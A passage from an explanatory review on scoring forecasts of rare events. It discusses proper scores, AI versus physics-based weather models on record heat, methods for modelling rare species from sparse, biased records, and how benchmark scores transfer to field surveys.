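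The public often judges forecasters in this way, because few people ask how good a forecast was until after a disaster. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists to prison for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters have a reason to predict disaster all the time. Ecologists make the same mistake if they score a species distribution model only at the sites where surveyors later found a rare orchid, because a model that marks the whole map as suitable would get a perfect score.

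### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A better score has to count the quiet days as well, and it should give forecasters no reason to exaggerate. The simplest one for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. The river from earlier has a 10% chance of flooding to 5 m tomorrow and otherwise stands at 1 m. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Forecasting 0% gives 0.10, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The score is proper because no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

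Multiplying the score on flood days by ten gives floods more weight, but it also rewards forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 53%, because 10 × 0.1 ÷ (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.53. Lerch and colleagues explain that any weight that depends on the outcome has this effect. Scoring only the flood days is the extreme case, with a weight of zero on all other days.

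The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature or water level. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1(y ≤ z) equal 1 if the observed value y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most z, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a deterministic forecast it equals the absolute error, so single-value and ensemble forecasts can be compared directly.

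For the river, the honest forecast has F = 0.9 between 1 m and 5 m. If the river floods, the score is 0.9² × 4 = 3.24 m, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.1² × 4 = 0.04 m. The expected score is 0.36 m, which is better than the expected absolute errors in the earlier table, 0.40 m for a forecast of 1 m and 0.72 m for a forecast of 1.4 m.

To concentrate on extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS integrates only over values above a threshold t that the scorer has fixed beforehand:

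twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

This is the same as replacing every forecast and observed value below t with t and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. The weight depends on the threshold and not on what happened, so the score remains proper. With a warning level of 3 m as the threshold, the river gives these scores in metres:

| Forecast | If the river floods | If it does not | Expected score |
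|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 5 m, 90% chance of 1 m | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 m or 1.4 m | 2.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 m | 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The forecaster who always says 5 m is perfect on flood days but by far the worst overall. The honest forecaster scores best overall, but only slightly better than one who never expects a flood. The simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows the same pattern. With a threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the constant one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better). Proper scores for rare events make exaggeration easy to detect, but it takes many cases to distinguish a good forecaster from an uninformed one.

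### The information in a deterministic forecast

A forecast that is too low on extreme days can still be useful to someone who knows how to read it. In the town with the 25°C afternoons, the temperature passes 35°C on about one in six days with a forecast of 32°C, but on fewer than one in a thousand days with a forecast of 25°C.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this information. (AIWP is AI weather prediction and NWP is numerical weather prediction.) The method takes a model's forecasts at one place over a year or so, together with what happened, and calculates the probability forecasts that would have had the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher original forecast never leads to a lower probability of exceeding any given value. The paper calls this lowest average the potential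 CRPS. It depends only on how a model ranks the days, so muting every extreme doesn't worsen a model's score if the days are still in the right order.

In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues gave four forecasters identical information but had each report a different number, such as the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. The root mean squared errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four. On real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days, with both models started from and scored against the same analysis. The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of the European Centre's ensemble, which suggests that potential CRPS is a fair guide to how well an ensemble based on the same model would do.

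These results were for all weather. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, added threshold weighting to see whether the ranking changes for extremes. The ranking changed very little, even with the threshold at the previous monthly record. GraphCast beat HRES at all lead times on record high and low temperatures, wind, rainfall, and high and low pressure when scored against ERA5. It generally stayed ahead when they scored both models against the European Centre's own analysis, although that version of GraphCast had extra training on data that included the test year. In that comparison, Pangu-Weather beat HRES mainly on wind and low-pressure records.

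Biegert and colleagues think that smoothing probably explains the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Smoothing weakens the extremes in the AI models' forecasts, but higher forecasts still tend to go with higher outcomes, which is what the potential CRPS measures.

The score is only "potential" because the recalibration uses outcomes from the test year, which no forecaster would have. This is a particular problem for records. Only about a third of the grid points had any heat record in 2020, and those had about three each, so the method fitted its record probabilities to very few cases. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, it could only predict values that had already occurred at that place, so it gave every new record a probability of zero, whichever model supplied the forecast. At the less extreme threshold of the 99th percentile,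 Pangu-Weather generally kept its lead over HRES in this stricter test, but the differences at individual places were small. In 93.5% of the combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others at this threshold.

They also summarise parallel work on the records of 2022, which compared HRES with operational versions of three AI models, all starting from the same analysis. HRES performed best when the researchers scored only the record-breaking cases. Under the threshold-weighted potential score, it was still best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models missed more records and HRES raised more false alarms, and calibration accounted for most of the change in ranking. So the choice of score explains much of the reported gap, but HRES appears to have had some real advantage in the first few days.

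### AI ensembles and the record heat of 2022

An AI ensemble produces probabilities directly, so researchers don't need to reconstruct them afterwards. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models from Google DeepMind. WeatherNext 2 is trained directly on the CRPS and produced 64 forecasts at a time. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a plausible weather pattern. It produced 56 forecasts at a time.

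They compared these with the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble, both raw and with a statistical correction of the kind that weather services often apply before publishing a forecast. For each grid cell and lead time, the correction replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution. Its mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean plus a seasonal cycle, and its variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

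The test covered temperature two metres above the ground in 351,848 land cells throughout 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that cell, month and hour of the day, so unusually warm nights counted as well as hot afternoons. The thresholds were fixed before the test year, and the proper scores included every case, whether or not a record occurred. The reference data came from the HRES analysis, which had 795,818 record cases in 2022.

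Over all temperatures, at three days ahead, the CRPS was 25% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the raw physics-based ensemble, 17% lower for WeatherGen and 14% lower for the corrected ensemble. The AI models' lead did not shrink on records:

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records over the raw ensemble, 3 days ahead | 24% | 21% | – | 14% |
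| Records observed for each record forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Records hotter than every member, all lead times | 9–17% | 11–21% | 39–45% | 9–16% |

Improvements were similar on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also accounts for how hot the records were. They were roughly 20% or more for the two AI models and 11–12% for the corrected ensemble. Both AI models beat the raw ensemble by a statistically significant margin at every threshold and lead time. They also beat the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 comparisons. Their advantage shrank at longer lead times. For the hottest 1% of temperatures, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

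The second row of the table shows calibration in the tail. The raw ensemble forecast too few records, which occurred about one and a half times as often as it predicted. The corrected ensemble forecast too many. For both AI models, the ratio of observed to forecast records was close to 1. When a record was broken, their probabilities for how far the temperature would exceed the old record were also reliable.

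In the third row, the raw ensemble had no member as hot as the observed temperature in about four of every ten record cases, against about one in eight for WeatherNext 2. This measure covers only cases that turned out to be records, so the forecaster's dilemma applies, and an ensemble can improve its figure just by spreading its members more widely. The corrected ensemble, for example, missed no more records than the AI models but forecast far too many. The Brier score is better evidence, and there the correction closed more than half of the gap between the raw ensemble and WeatherNext 2. Much of the raw ensemble's trouble with records therefore came from known biases and too narrow a spread, which a simple formula can partly correct.

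On 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all broke their 1979–2017 temperature records. Four and a half days earlier, all the models gave similar forecasts for London. As the day approached, the raw physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and the observed temperature was higher than every member's forecast at 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, WeatherGen in particular, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, the AI models' forecasts were too hot at first but improved later, while both versions of the physics-based ensemble were too cool at every lead time shown.

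The lead on records also varied by region and was largest in Asia, where WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score by 31–32%. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, the improvement was 9–12% for WeatherNext 2 and 1–2% for WeatherGen.

### Why HRES did well on records

Wessel and colleagues also compared HRES with the average of the physics-based ensemble. On records, HRES predicted the higher temperature in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. They attribute these results to HRES being a single simulation, which does not shrink towards the mean, and conclude that the results do not show that HRES is a better forecast.

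This explanation seems incomplete, since the river example showed that being a single simulation is not enough to give smaller errors on extremes. It also wouldn't account for the 80%. In the town, a single simulation would be hotter than the mean forecast on only half of the 35°C days, and it would also average 30°C. Besides the possible advantages already mentioned, HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, and the reference data came from HRES's own analysis, so HRES may have matched local temperatures in mountains and along coasts more closely.

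### The station check and the limits of the test

The two AI models had received extra training on the HRES analysis, which was also the reference data for the test. To see whether this had helped them, Wessel and colleagues repeated the test with ERA5 as the reference, and the results became mixed. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, when it is night over most land, and the AI models had the better one at 84 hours, when it is day. Only 317,268 cases were records in both datasets, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis.

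They then turned to thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, with each station's own 1979–2017 maximum as the record. Neither AI model had trained directly on these readings, although both ERA5 and the HRES analysis draw on them. The AI models came out ahead again:

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for station records, 72 hours ahead | 10% | 7% |
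| Improvement in Brier score for station records, 84 hours ahead | 19% | 16% |

The comparison with station records is the most independent evidence in the study, and it supports the AI models. But their lead at 72 hours was less than half as large as when forecasts were scored against the HRES analysis, and all the ensembles missed far more records. About 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The ensembles probably missed more records partly because a grid cell tens of kilometres across cannot reproduce the temperature at one thermometer.

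The study covers one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly in space and time and provides many records. Wessel and colleagues leave open how AI models would do on tropical cyclones or extreme rain. A few large heatwaves strongly influence the results for individual regions. The physics-based ensemble is the 2022 version, which the European Centre has since upgraded to a finer grid. The statistical correction is much simpler than what many weather services use.

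The records were also not all new to the models. The maximum for each cell came from 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 in the public archive of 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. A 2022 temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum may therefore have been no higher than one from 2019 in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They claim only that any such limits did not make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat.

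## The view that rare cases fail because data are scarce and unevenly weighted

Ecologists who model thousands of species at once often attribute failures on rare cases to practical problems with data and training. Rare species have few records, most records come from places that are easy to reach, and ordinary training gives nearly all its weight to common species. If these are the main causes, better data handling and training should fix most of the failures.

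Lomba, Pellissier and colleagues (2010) named the underlying problem in *Overcoming the rare species modelling paradox*. Conservationists most need maps of rare species, but these species are the hardest to model because they have the fewest records. The maps matter because the International Union for Conservation of Nature uses change in a species' range as one of the criteria for deciding how threatened it is, and for many rare species nobody knows the range well.

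With few records, a model easily overfits. A common rule of thumb is to have ten records for every predictor, such as temperature or soil acidity. By that rule, a model for a plant with 20 records could use only two predictors, although the plant's range may depend on a dozen. A model that used all twelve could probably combine them in a way that matches the 20 sites by chance and fails elsewhere.

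### Ensembles of small models

Lomba and colleagues got round this limit by using only two predictors at a time. They fitted a small model to every possible pair of predictors and averaged the results. With K pairs, the prediction for a site x is

[ w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_K f_K(x) ] ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where f₁ is the model for the first pair and its weight w₁ is larger the better that model predicts records left out of the fitting. Each small model has too few parameters to overfit badly, while the average still draws on all the predictors. For their test species, a plant found only on the Iberian Peninsula, each ensemble combined 630 models, which is the number of pairs that 36 predictors give. The maps were excellent by the usual measures, but this was one species.

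*Overcoming limitations of modelling rare species by using ensembles of small models* (2015) extended the test to 107 rare and under-sampled plants in Switzerland. The ensembles predicted better than standard models, and their advantage was larger for rarer species. Breiner, Bergamini and colleagues described this work in a blog post, *A New Modelling Strategy for Conservation Practice?* (2016). A reader objected that the result was close to circular, because the study had used AUC both to weight the models and to evaluate them. They replied that the standard models were also weighted by AUC, and that the ensembles also did better on other measures and on independent data for the rare species. They agreed with the reader that hundreds of small models together are not a simple model. Botanists who used one of the resulting maps to search the Swiss Alps for the daisy *Leucanthemum halleri*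 found sites that were missing from the database.

Cerrejón, Valeria and colleagues (2022) tried the method on scarcer data in *Small but visible*. Their 389 plots in the boreal forest of western Quebec contained 214 species of bryophytes (mosses and liverworts), of which 142 had fewer than 30 records. Of these 142, they left out the 90 with fewer than five records and modelled the other 52, using five predictors from satellite and radar data. The ensembles ranked sites better than chance for 38 species, with an AUC above 0.8 for 19 of them, and did no better than chance for the other 14.

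Species with fewer records tended to have a higher AUC (a correlation of −0.34), so Cerrejón and colleagues conclude that the method works best for the rarest bryophytes. The evidence for this is weak. Each test held back a fifth of the records, which is a single site for a species with five records. Tests of this kind were also used to choose which small models entered the ensemble, and there were no independent data, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

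### How training neglects rare species

A model of many species usually predicts the probability p that each one is present at a site. The standard loss is −log p if the species is there and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. Suppose one plant grows at half of all sites and another at one site in 1,000. A model that predicts just these frequencies at every site has an average loss of 0.69 on the common plant and 0.008 on the rare one. Predicting the common plant perfectly would therefore lower the total loss nearly 90 times as much as predicting the rare one perfectly.

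*STELLAR* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models of North American birds. Two of the five existing models it tested scored zero on most of the 20 rarest birds in the data because they almost never predicted them. These zeros may exaggerate the failure, since the rarest of these birds appears on only about 2% of volunteers' checklists, and even a good model will rarely assign it a high enough probability to predict that it is present.

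The records are also concentrated in places where people go. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a large test of plant models, cite an estimate that less than 7% of the Earth's 5 km grid cells contain any record of any species. Among the 198 million cells, each about 10 m across, in the training data of van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, the median cell has one record and the busiest has 557,649. They write the expected rate of sightings of species s at a place x as

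λₛ(x) = αₛ(x) × eₛ(x),

where α is how common the species is there and e is how much effort people put into recording it. A count of zero can mean that the species is absent (α = 0) or that nobody has looked (e = 0), and sightings alone cannot distinguish the two.

Many models still treat missing records as absences. *Tighnari v2* (2026), which describes a model of plant distributions, reports that survey plots most often list 10 species, while presence-only records most often list one and over 99% of them list fewer than three. If someone uploads only a photograph of an orchid, a model that treats missing records as absences learns that the grass around the orchid doesn't grow there.

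### Correcting for where people look

Because presence-only data contain no absences, modellers have to supply some places for comparison. They can pick random points on the map, or they can use places where someone recorded a different species, known as target-group background points. If people put the same effort into every species, effort cancels out of the comparison:

share of the records at x that are species s = αₛ(x)e(x) ÷ [α₁(x)e(x) + α₂(x)e(x) + …] = αₛ(x) ÷ [α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …].

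In an invented example, an orchid is twice as common in a remote valley as in a meadow beside a road:

| | Roadside meadow | Remote valley |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 100 | 1 |
| Orchids recorded per visit | 1 | 2 |
| Other plants recorded per visit | 9 | 8 |
| Total orchid records | 100 | 2 |
| Orchids as a share of all records | 10% | 20% |

The shares give the correct ratio of two to one between the meadow and the valley, whereas the number of records makes the meadow look 50 times better. The shares are correct partly because the two places have the same number of plants. If a visitor to the valley recorded 98 other plants, the orchid's share would fall to 2% even though just as many orchids grew there. The method also fails when people look harder for some species than for others, as birdwatchers do in good warbler habitat. Van Merriënboer and colleagues call this an irreducible limitation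 of presence-only data, which only surveys that also record absences could remove.

Thinning removes repeated records of the same organism, such as a rare bird in a city park that fifty people report. To decide how much to thin, Van Merriënboer and colleagues calculated the probability that two sightings close together in space and time belong to different species. This probability falls as the distance and interval shrink, because more of the pairs are repeat sightings of one animal or plant. It levels off at about 0.83 for sightings on the same day within about 600 m. They therefore kept at most one record per species per day in each cell of that size, which removed 839 million records, or 28.8%.

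Busy places still dominate after thinning, so they also changed how often training uses each cell. If a cell has N records, the chance of drawing it is proportional to

N^T, with T between 0 and 1.

At T = 1, training draws a cell with 10,000 records 10,000 times as often as a cell with one record. At T = 0.5 it draws the larger cell 100 times as often, and at T = 0 it draws both equally often. Predictions for unvisited regions were best at T = 0.5, with a score of 0.115, compared with 0.107 at both T = 0 and T = 1.

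### Giving rare species more weight

Class weights make each species count equally in the loss, however many records it has. Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues (2024), in *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling*, proposed them as an alternative to discarding records of common species, which wastes data. In the version that Arens and colleagues use, the loss for one species at one site is

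−(n ÷ n₁) × log p where someone recorded the species, and

−(n ÷ n₀) × log(1 − p) where people recorded only other species,

with n the total number of sites, n₁ the number with the species and n₀ the number without it. With a million sites, each record of a plant found at 100 of them has a weight of 10,000, and each record of a plant found at 100,000 has a weight of 10. Both plants' records then add up to a total weight of one million. The drawback is that a single misidentified specimen of the rare plant counts as much as 1,000 correct records of the common one. Arens and colleagues also consider using the square root of the weights, which would reduce that ratio to about 32.

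*OCELOT* handles overall rarity with a prior offset. Before the model applies the function that turns a score into a probability, it calculates the score for species s as

zₛ = h·wₛ + log[πₛ ÷ (1 − πₛ)].

Here h is a list of numbers that the network computes from the place, wₛ is a list of the same length for the species, and h·wₛ is the sum of their products. The last term is the offset, in which πₛ is the species' share of all records worldwide. For a species that makes up one record in a million, the offset is −13.8. If the place adds 4.6 to the score, the odds rise a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. The network therefore only has to learn where the species is more or less common than usual, and doesn't have to estimate its overall rarity from a few records.

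An offset by itself doesn't make a model predict rare species more often, so a species' overall rarity can count against it twice when a conservation group combines the map with a classifier that identifies animals in camera-trap images. To prevent this, Van Merriënboer and colleagues recommend multiplying the classifier's probability for each species by the map's and then dividing by πₛ.

### Borrowing from other species

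Erickson and Smith (2023) describe ensembles of small models and multi-species models as the two promising approaches for rare species. In a multi-species model, predictions for rare species "borrow strength" from data on common ones. For example, Deneu, Servajean and colleagues trained one network on 4,520 French plant species with an average of only 22 records each (*Convolutional neural networks improve species distribution modelling by capturing the spatial structure*, 2021). The network learned a single description of the landscape for all the species and predicted rare ones noticeably better than simpler models did.

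*OCELOT* also uses the family tree. It builds each species' list of numbers by adding three parts:

wₛ = (part for the species) + (part for its genus) + (part for its family).

Every cactus record helps to train the part of the model that all cacti share, so predictions for a cactus species with few records start from what the model has learned about cacti in general. For the rarest 5% of the modelled species, the genus has up to 34 times as many records as the species. The method relies on related species tolerating similar conditions, which is often true within genera and families.

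Adding data on common species can also make predictions for rare ones worse. In *Improving prediction of rare species' distribution from community data*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modelled six fish species that turned up in only 3–12% of their trawls in the Yellow Sea, with and without data on 31 common species. The added data sometimes helped a plain neural network a lot, raising its AUC for the blackhead seabream from 0.63 to 0.93. But a random forest that used the seabream's records alone already reached 0.95, and the added data raised it only to 0.96. For the black scraper, the added data lowered the random forest's AUC from 0.80 to 0.78. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a rare species responds to different conditions from the common ones, the larger amount of data on common species can hide its pattern.

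### SAGE: 5,771 plants in four groups

Arens and colleagues tested most of these remedies in one study. They trained models on 89.8 million presence-only records of 5,771 plant species from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility and evaluated them on 53,336 survey plots where botanists had listed every plant. They used a fifth of the plots to tune the models and the rest for the final scores. Each species was scored only in the countries or regions where it is native, so that models gained no credit for easy predictions, such as the absence of an alpine flower from the Sahara.

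They divided the plants by two measures. Sampling effort is the share of 1 km cells in a species' range with at least one record of any plant. Relative prevalence is the share of those visited cells that have a record of the species in question. Together with the size of the range, they give the number of cells with records:

records = sampling effort × relative prevalence × range size.

Two plants can each have 20 records for different reasons. People may have visited only 2,000 of the 100,000 cells in the first plant's range and found it in 1% of them, but visited 400 of the 1,000 cells in the second plant's range and found it in 5%. For the first plant, the main need is for people to visit more of its range. Low relative prevalence is harder to interpret, since a plant may be scarce or people may ignore it.

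Splitting both measures at the median gives four groups. The table shows the average AUC, multiplied by 100, for two single-species methods and for a neural network that models all the plants together. Each row below the basic network adds one change and keeps the earlier ones.

| | All species | Poorly surveyed range, seldom recorded | Poorly surveyed range, often recorded | Well-surveyed range, seldom recorded | Well-surveyed range, often recorded |
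|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median records per species | 1,626 | 403 | 1,532 | 1,306 | 11,851 |
| MaxEnt | 84.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 83.8 |
| Random forest | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| Basic network | 83.3 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| + merging of records within 1 km | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| + about 1,000 sites per species | 84.2 | 84.9 | 81.8 | 86.8 | 83.5 |
| + larger network | 84.5 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
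| + new loss | 85.8 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 84.9 |

AUCs cannot be compared across columns, because AUC also depends on how easy a species' absences are to recognise. Within a column, the changes helped most where data were poorest. They added 4.2 points for seldom recorded plants in poorly surveyed ranges and 1.1 points for the best-recorded group. The gain was 6.7 points for plants in the lowest tenth on both measures.

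Merging records accounts for more than half of the gain in the most data-poor group, although it slightly lowered the scores in well-surveyed ranges. Merging removes repeats and a contradiction that arises when one network learns all species together. If one person records an orchid and another records a daisy 50 m away, the network receives two examples with the same climate and soil, one with the orchid present and one with it absent. After merging, both plants are present in the same cell.

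Limiting each species to 1,000 sites had a small effect, but limiting each to 10 lowered the average to 80.8. Making the network larger added 0.3 points, and using a transformer, a more complex design, added another 0.3 but took about 35 times as long to train. Data preparation and the loss function mattered more than the choice of network, as expected under this view. The improved network also needed less than 6% of the original sites and trained in 17 minutes instead of about three hours.

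The new loss brought the largest single gain in the overall average, but little of it came from class weights. The earlier versions had used both random and target-group background points. Dropping the random points raised the average from 84.5 to 85.5, and adding class weights raised it only to 85.7. With random points alone, the average was 80.1. For these plants, interpreting missing records correctly improved the average far more than giving rare species extra weight.

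The network's gain of 6.7 points was also measured from a weak starting point. The random forest modelled each species separately, but it already used merged records, target-group points and balanced classes. In the most data-poor of the four groups, it scored 86.6, against 86.5 for the improved network. Its lead in that group was larger on a second score, which combines precision and recall and is zero for random guessing, at 88.0 against 85.2. Most of the network's improvement was therefore catching up with a method that ecologists already had. The network did slightly better than the random forest for seldom recorded plants in well-surveyed ranges, and it may help with some extreme cases. The Moroccan mugwort *Artemisia mesatlantica* has a single record in the training data, and the network predicted its distribution better than the random forest did.

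The survey plots are an imperfect reference. Half of them cover 100 m² or less, while the models predict for 1 km² cells, so a plant can grow in a cell but be missing from the plot. Arens and colleagues repeated the scoring with more weight on cells where botanists had surveyed a larger area. The scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### OCELOT: two billion records and unvisited regions

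Van Merriënboer and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked whether a model can predict which species live in regions with no records. Camera traps and sound recorders are often used in such regions. They started with 2.91 billion records of 480,013 species, thinned these to 2.07 billion records, and kept the 100,000 species with the most records.

The model was tested with block hold-outs, in which whole squares of land about 9, 38, 150 or 600 km across were removed from training. For each species, the model ranked places in the held-out squares. The score depended on how many of the top 500 places had a record of that species, with the highest ranks counting most. A score of 0 matches random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

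The largest improvement came from better information about each place. A version given only the coordinates scored 0.076 on average. Adding a summary of satellite images, which reflects vegetation, terrain and human land use, raised the score to 0.115, a 51% improvement. At 600 km the relative gain was larger, at 68%, but the score was only 0.057, compared with 0.164 at about 10 km.

Sharing across genus and family had a much smaller effect. For the third of species with the fewest records, it raised the score from 0.072 to 0.075. The difference was statistically significant over five training runs, but it closed less than a tenth of the gap with the most common third, which scored 0.112. Also sharing across order and class raised the rare third's score only to 0.076.

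These scores are calculated from the same kind of sightings as the training data. If a model correctly predicts that a species lives at a held-out site where nobody has reported it, the prediction counts as wrong. This probably happens more often with inconspicuous species than with popular ones, so some of the remaining gap between rare and common species may come from the test rather than the model.

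### The species that nobody could test

The rarest species are missing from both of these tests. Arens and colleagues needed at least 30 cells with a plant to score it reliably, so they left out every species found in fewer. Of the 42,677 kinds of plant in the survey collection, 5,771 remained after this and other filters. Even the group with the least data, out of four, has a median of 403 training records per species, compared with 5 to 29 for the Quebec bryophytes. The mugwort with a single training record was included only because botanists had found it in at least 30 cells during the surveys.

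*OCELOT* covers 100,000 species, the least recorded of which has 132 records. The model cannot predict the 380,013 species left out, which together make up 0.34% of the thinned data and average fewer than 20 records each. Kong and colleagues kept only the 100 most frequently reported birds in North America, so even the rarest bird in their data appears on thousands of checklists.

The remedies may help these missing species more than the tested ones, since most of the gains grew as records became scarcer. But with only three records for a species, there is very little to correct or reweight, and borrowing information from related species works only if they live in the same places. The bryophyte study comes closest to testing such cases, but it also excluded species with fewer than five records.

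## The view that benchmark scores do not carry over to rare cases in the field

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers compare models. The large tests of plant and bird models were benchmarks, and they left out the rarest species for lack of records. Some biologists argue that even for species a benchmark includes, the score holds only under conditions like those in the test data. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, conclude that only a test on data from the place where a model will be used can show whether it works there.

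### Why a score might not transfer

A model's error rate on test images predicts its error rate in use only if both sets of images vary in the same way. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that this almost never holds for open-ended tasks. When a model is used to detect one animal in camera-trap pictures, the distance, the angle, the background and the other species nearby can combine in a vast number of ways. Ten distances, ten angles, a hundred backgrounds and twenty other species already make 200,000 combinations, and a test set of 20,000 pictures covers at most a tenth of them. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray do not discuss rare species in particular, but the argument applies most strongly to them, because a species with 20 test pictures from two cameras has been tested against only two backgrounds.

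The main example for this view is a network trained on more than three million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (2020) describes the tests, which used first the tenth of the images withheld from training and then four outside collections, including one from Missouri and one from Saskatchewan. The 36% is the worst result, so it doesn't show how much accuracy usually falls.

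A benchmark can also mislead people about which model to choose. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite research on the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked the output by hand. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Murray adds that a failing model can still seem "very confident in its conclusions".

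They propose that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also suggest linking to preview tools, web pages where anyone can run a model on their own labelled images before deciding whether to use it.

### Six lizards in New Zealand

In *Ground‐Truthing of MaxEnt Models Reveals Poor Predictive Accuracy for Lizards*, Bourke, Bennington and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of local test this view calls for. They wanted to know whether surveyors could use maps built from existing records to decide where to look for lizards in the Mackenzie Basin, a dry upland in the South Island. They built a MaxEnt model for each of three common and three rare species, using sightings from a government database that goes back to the 1900s. The seven predictors included slope, rainfall, sunshine and land use on a 100 m grid. Two of the rare skinks had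 only 27 and 51 sightings, so they added 18 and 37 records of closely related species.

They tested each model twice. For cross-validation, they divided the map into a checkerboard, fitted the model to the records in half the squares and checked how highly it ranked the records in the other half. Then, in the summer of 2022/23, they set traps baited with canned pear, most of them at random points on public conservation land, and compared the models' predictions with the catches. The survey produced 2,048 trap records.

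| | Records used to build the model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC in the new survey | Trap records with the species | True skill statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass skink (common) | 629 | 0.709 | 0.528 | 138 | −0.204 |
| McCann's skink (common) | 1,474 | 0.826 | 0.638 | 369 | 0.398 |
| Southern Alps gecko (common) | 963 | 0.825 | 0.570 | 96 | 0.094 |
| Mackenzie skink (rare) | 38 | 0.830 | 0.829 | 8 | 0.589 |
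| Roamatimati skink (rare) | 59 | 0.885 | 0.596 | 113 | 0.372 |
| Scree skink (rare) | 88 | 0.801 | 0.955 | 4 | 0.910 |

The true skill statistic in the last column is recall minus the false alarm rate, the measure Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts.

For the common species, the AUC fell by 0.18 to 0.26. The maps for the grass skink and the gecko ranked the traps little better than chance. The grass skink's negative score means that traps caught it less often in places the model marked as suitable than in places the model marked as unsuitable.

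The survey was a harder test than cross-validation, which probably explains part of the fall. Cross-validation compared sightings with random points within 50 km of them, including lakes and forests where these lizards seldom live. The survey compared traps that caught a species with traps in the same basin that did not. A model that had learned only that skinks avoid lakes would do well on the first test and badly on the second. But a surveyor deciding where to put the next trap needs to know which parts of the basin a species uses. Bourke and colleagues also point out that lizards choose their habitat at the scale of a single shrub, which is much smaller than a 100 m grid cell, and that the models had no data on predators.

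The models for two of the rare species scored higher than those for the common ones, but Bourke and colleagues don't trust these scores because they rest on so few places. All four scree skinks came from two grid squares, so the AUC of 0.955 depends on two predictions. Assuming two catches per square, the AUC would have been about 0.73 if one square had ranked in the middle instead of near the top. The Mackenzie skink's AUC rests on eight catches and has a reported uncertainty of ±0.156.

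Catching more animals did not solve the problem. The roamatimati skink had 113 trap records, but 112 of them came from four squares. The AUC for this species dropped by 0.289 according to the study's results table, but by 0.065 according to its text.

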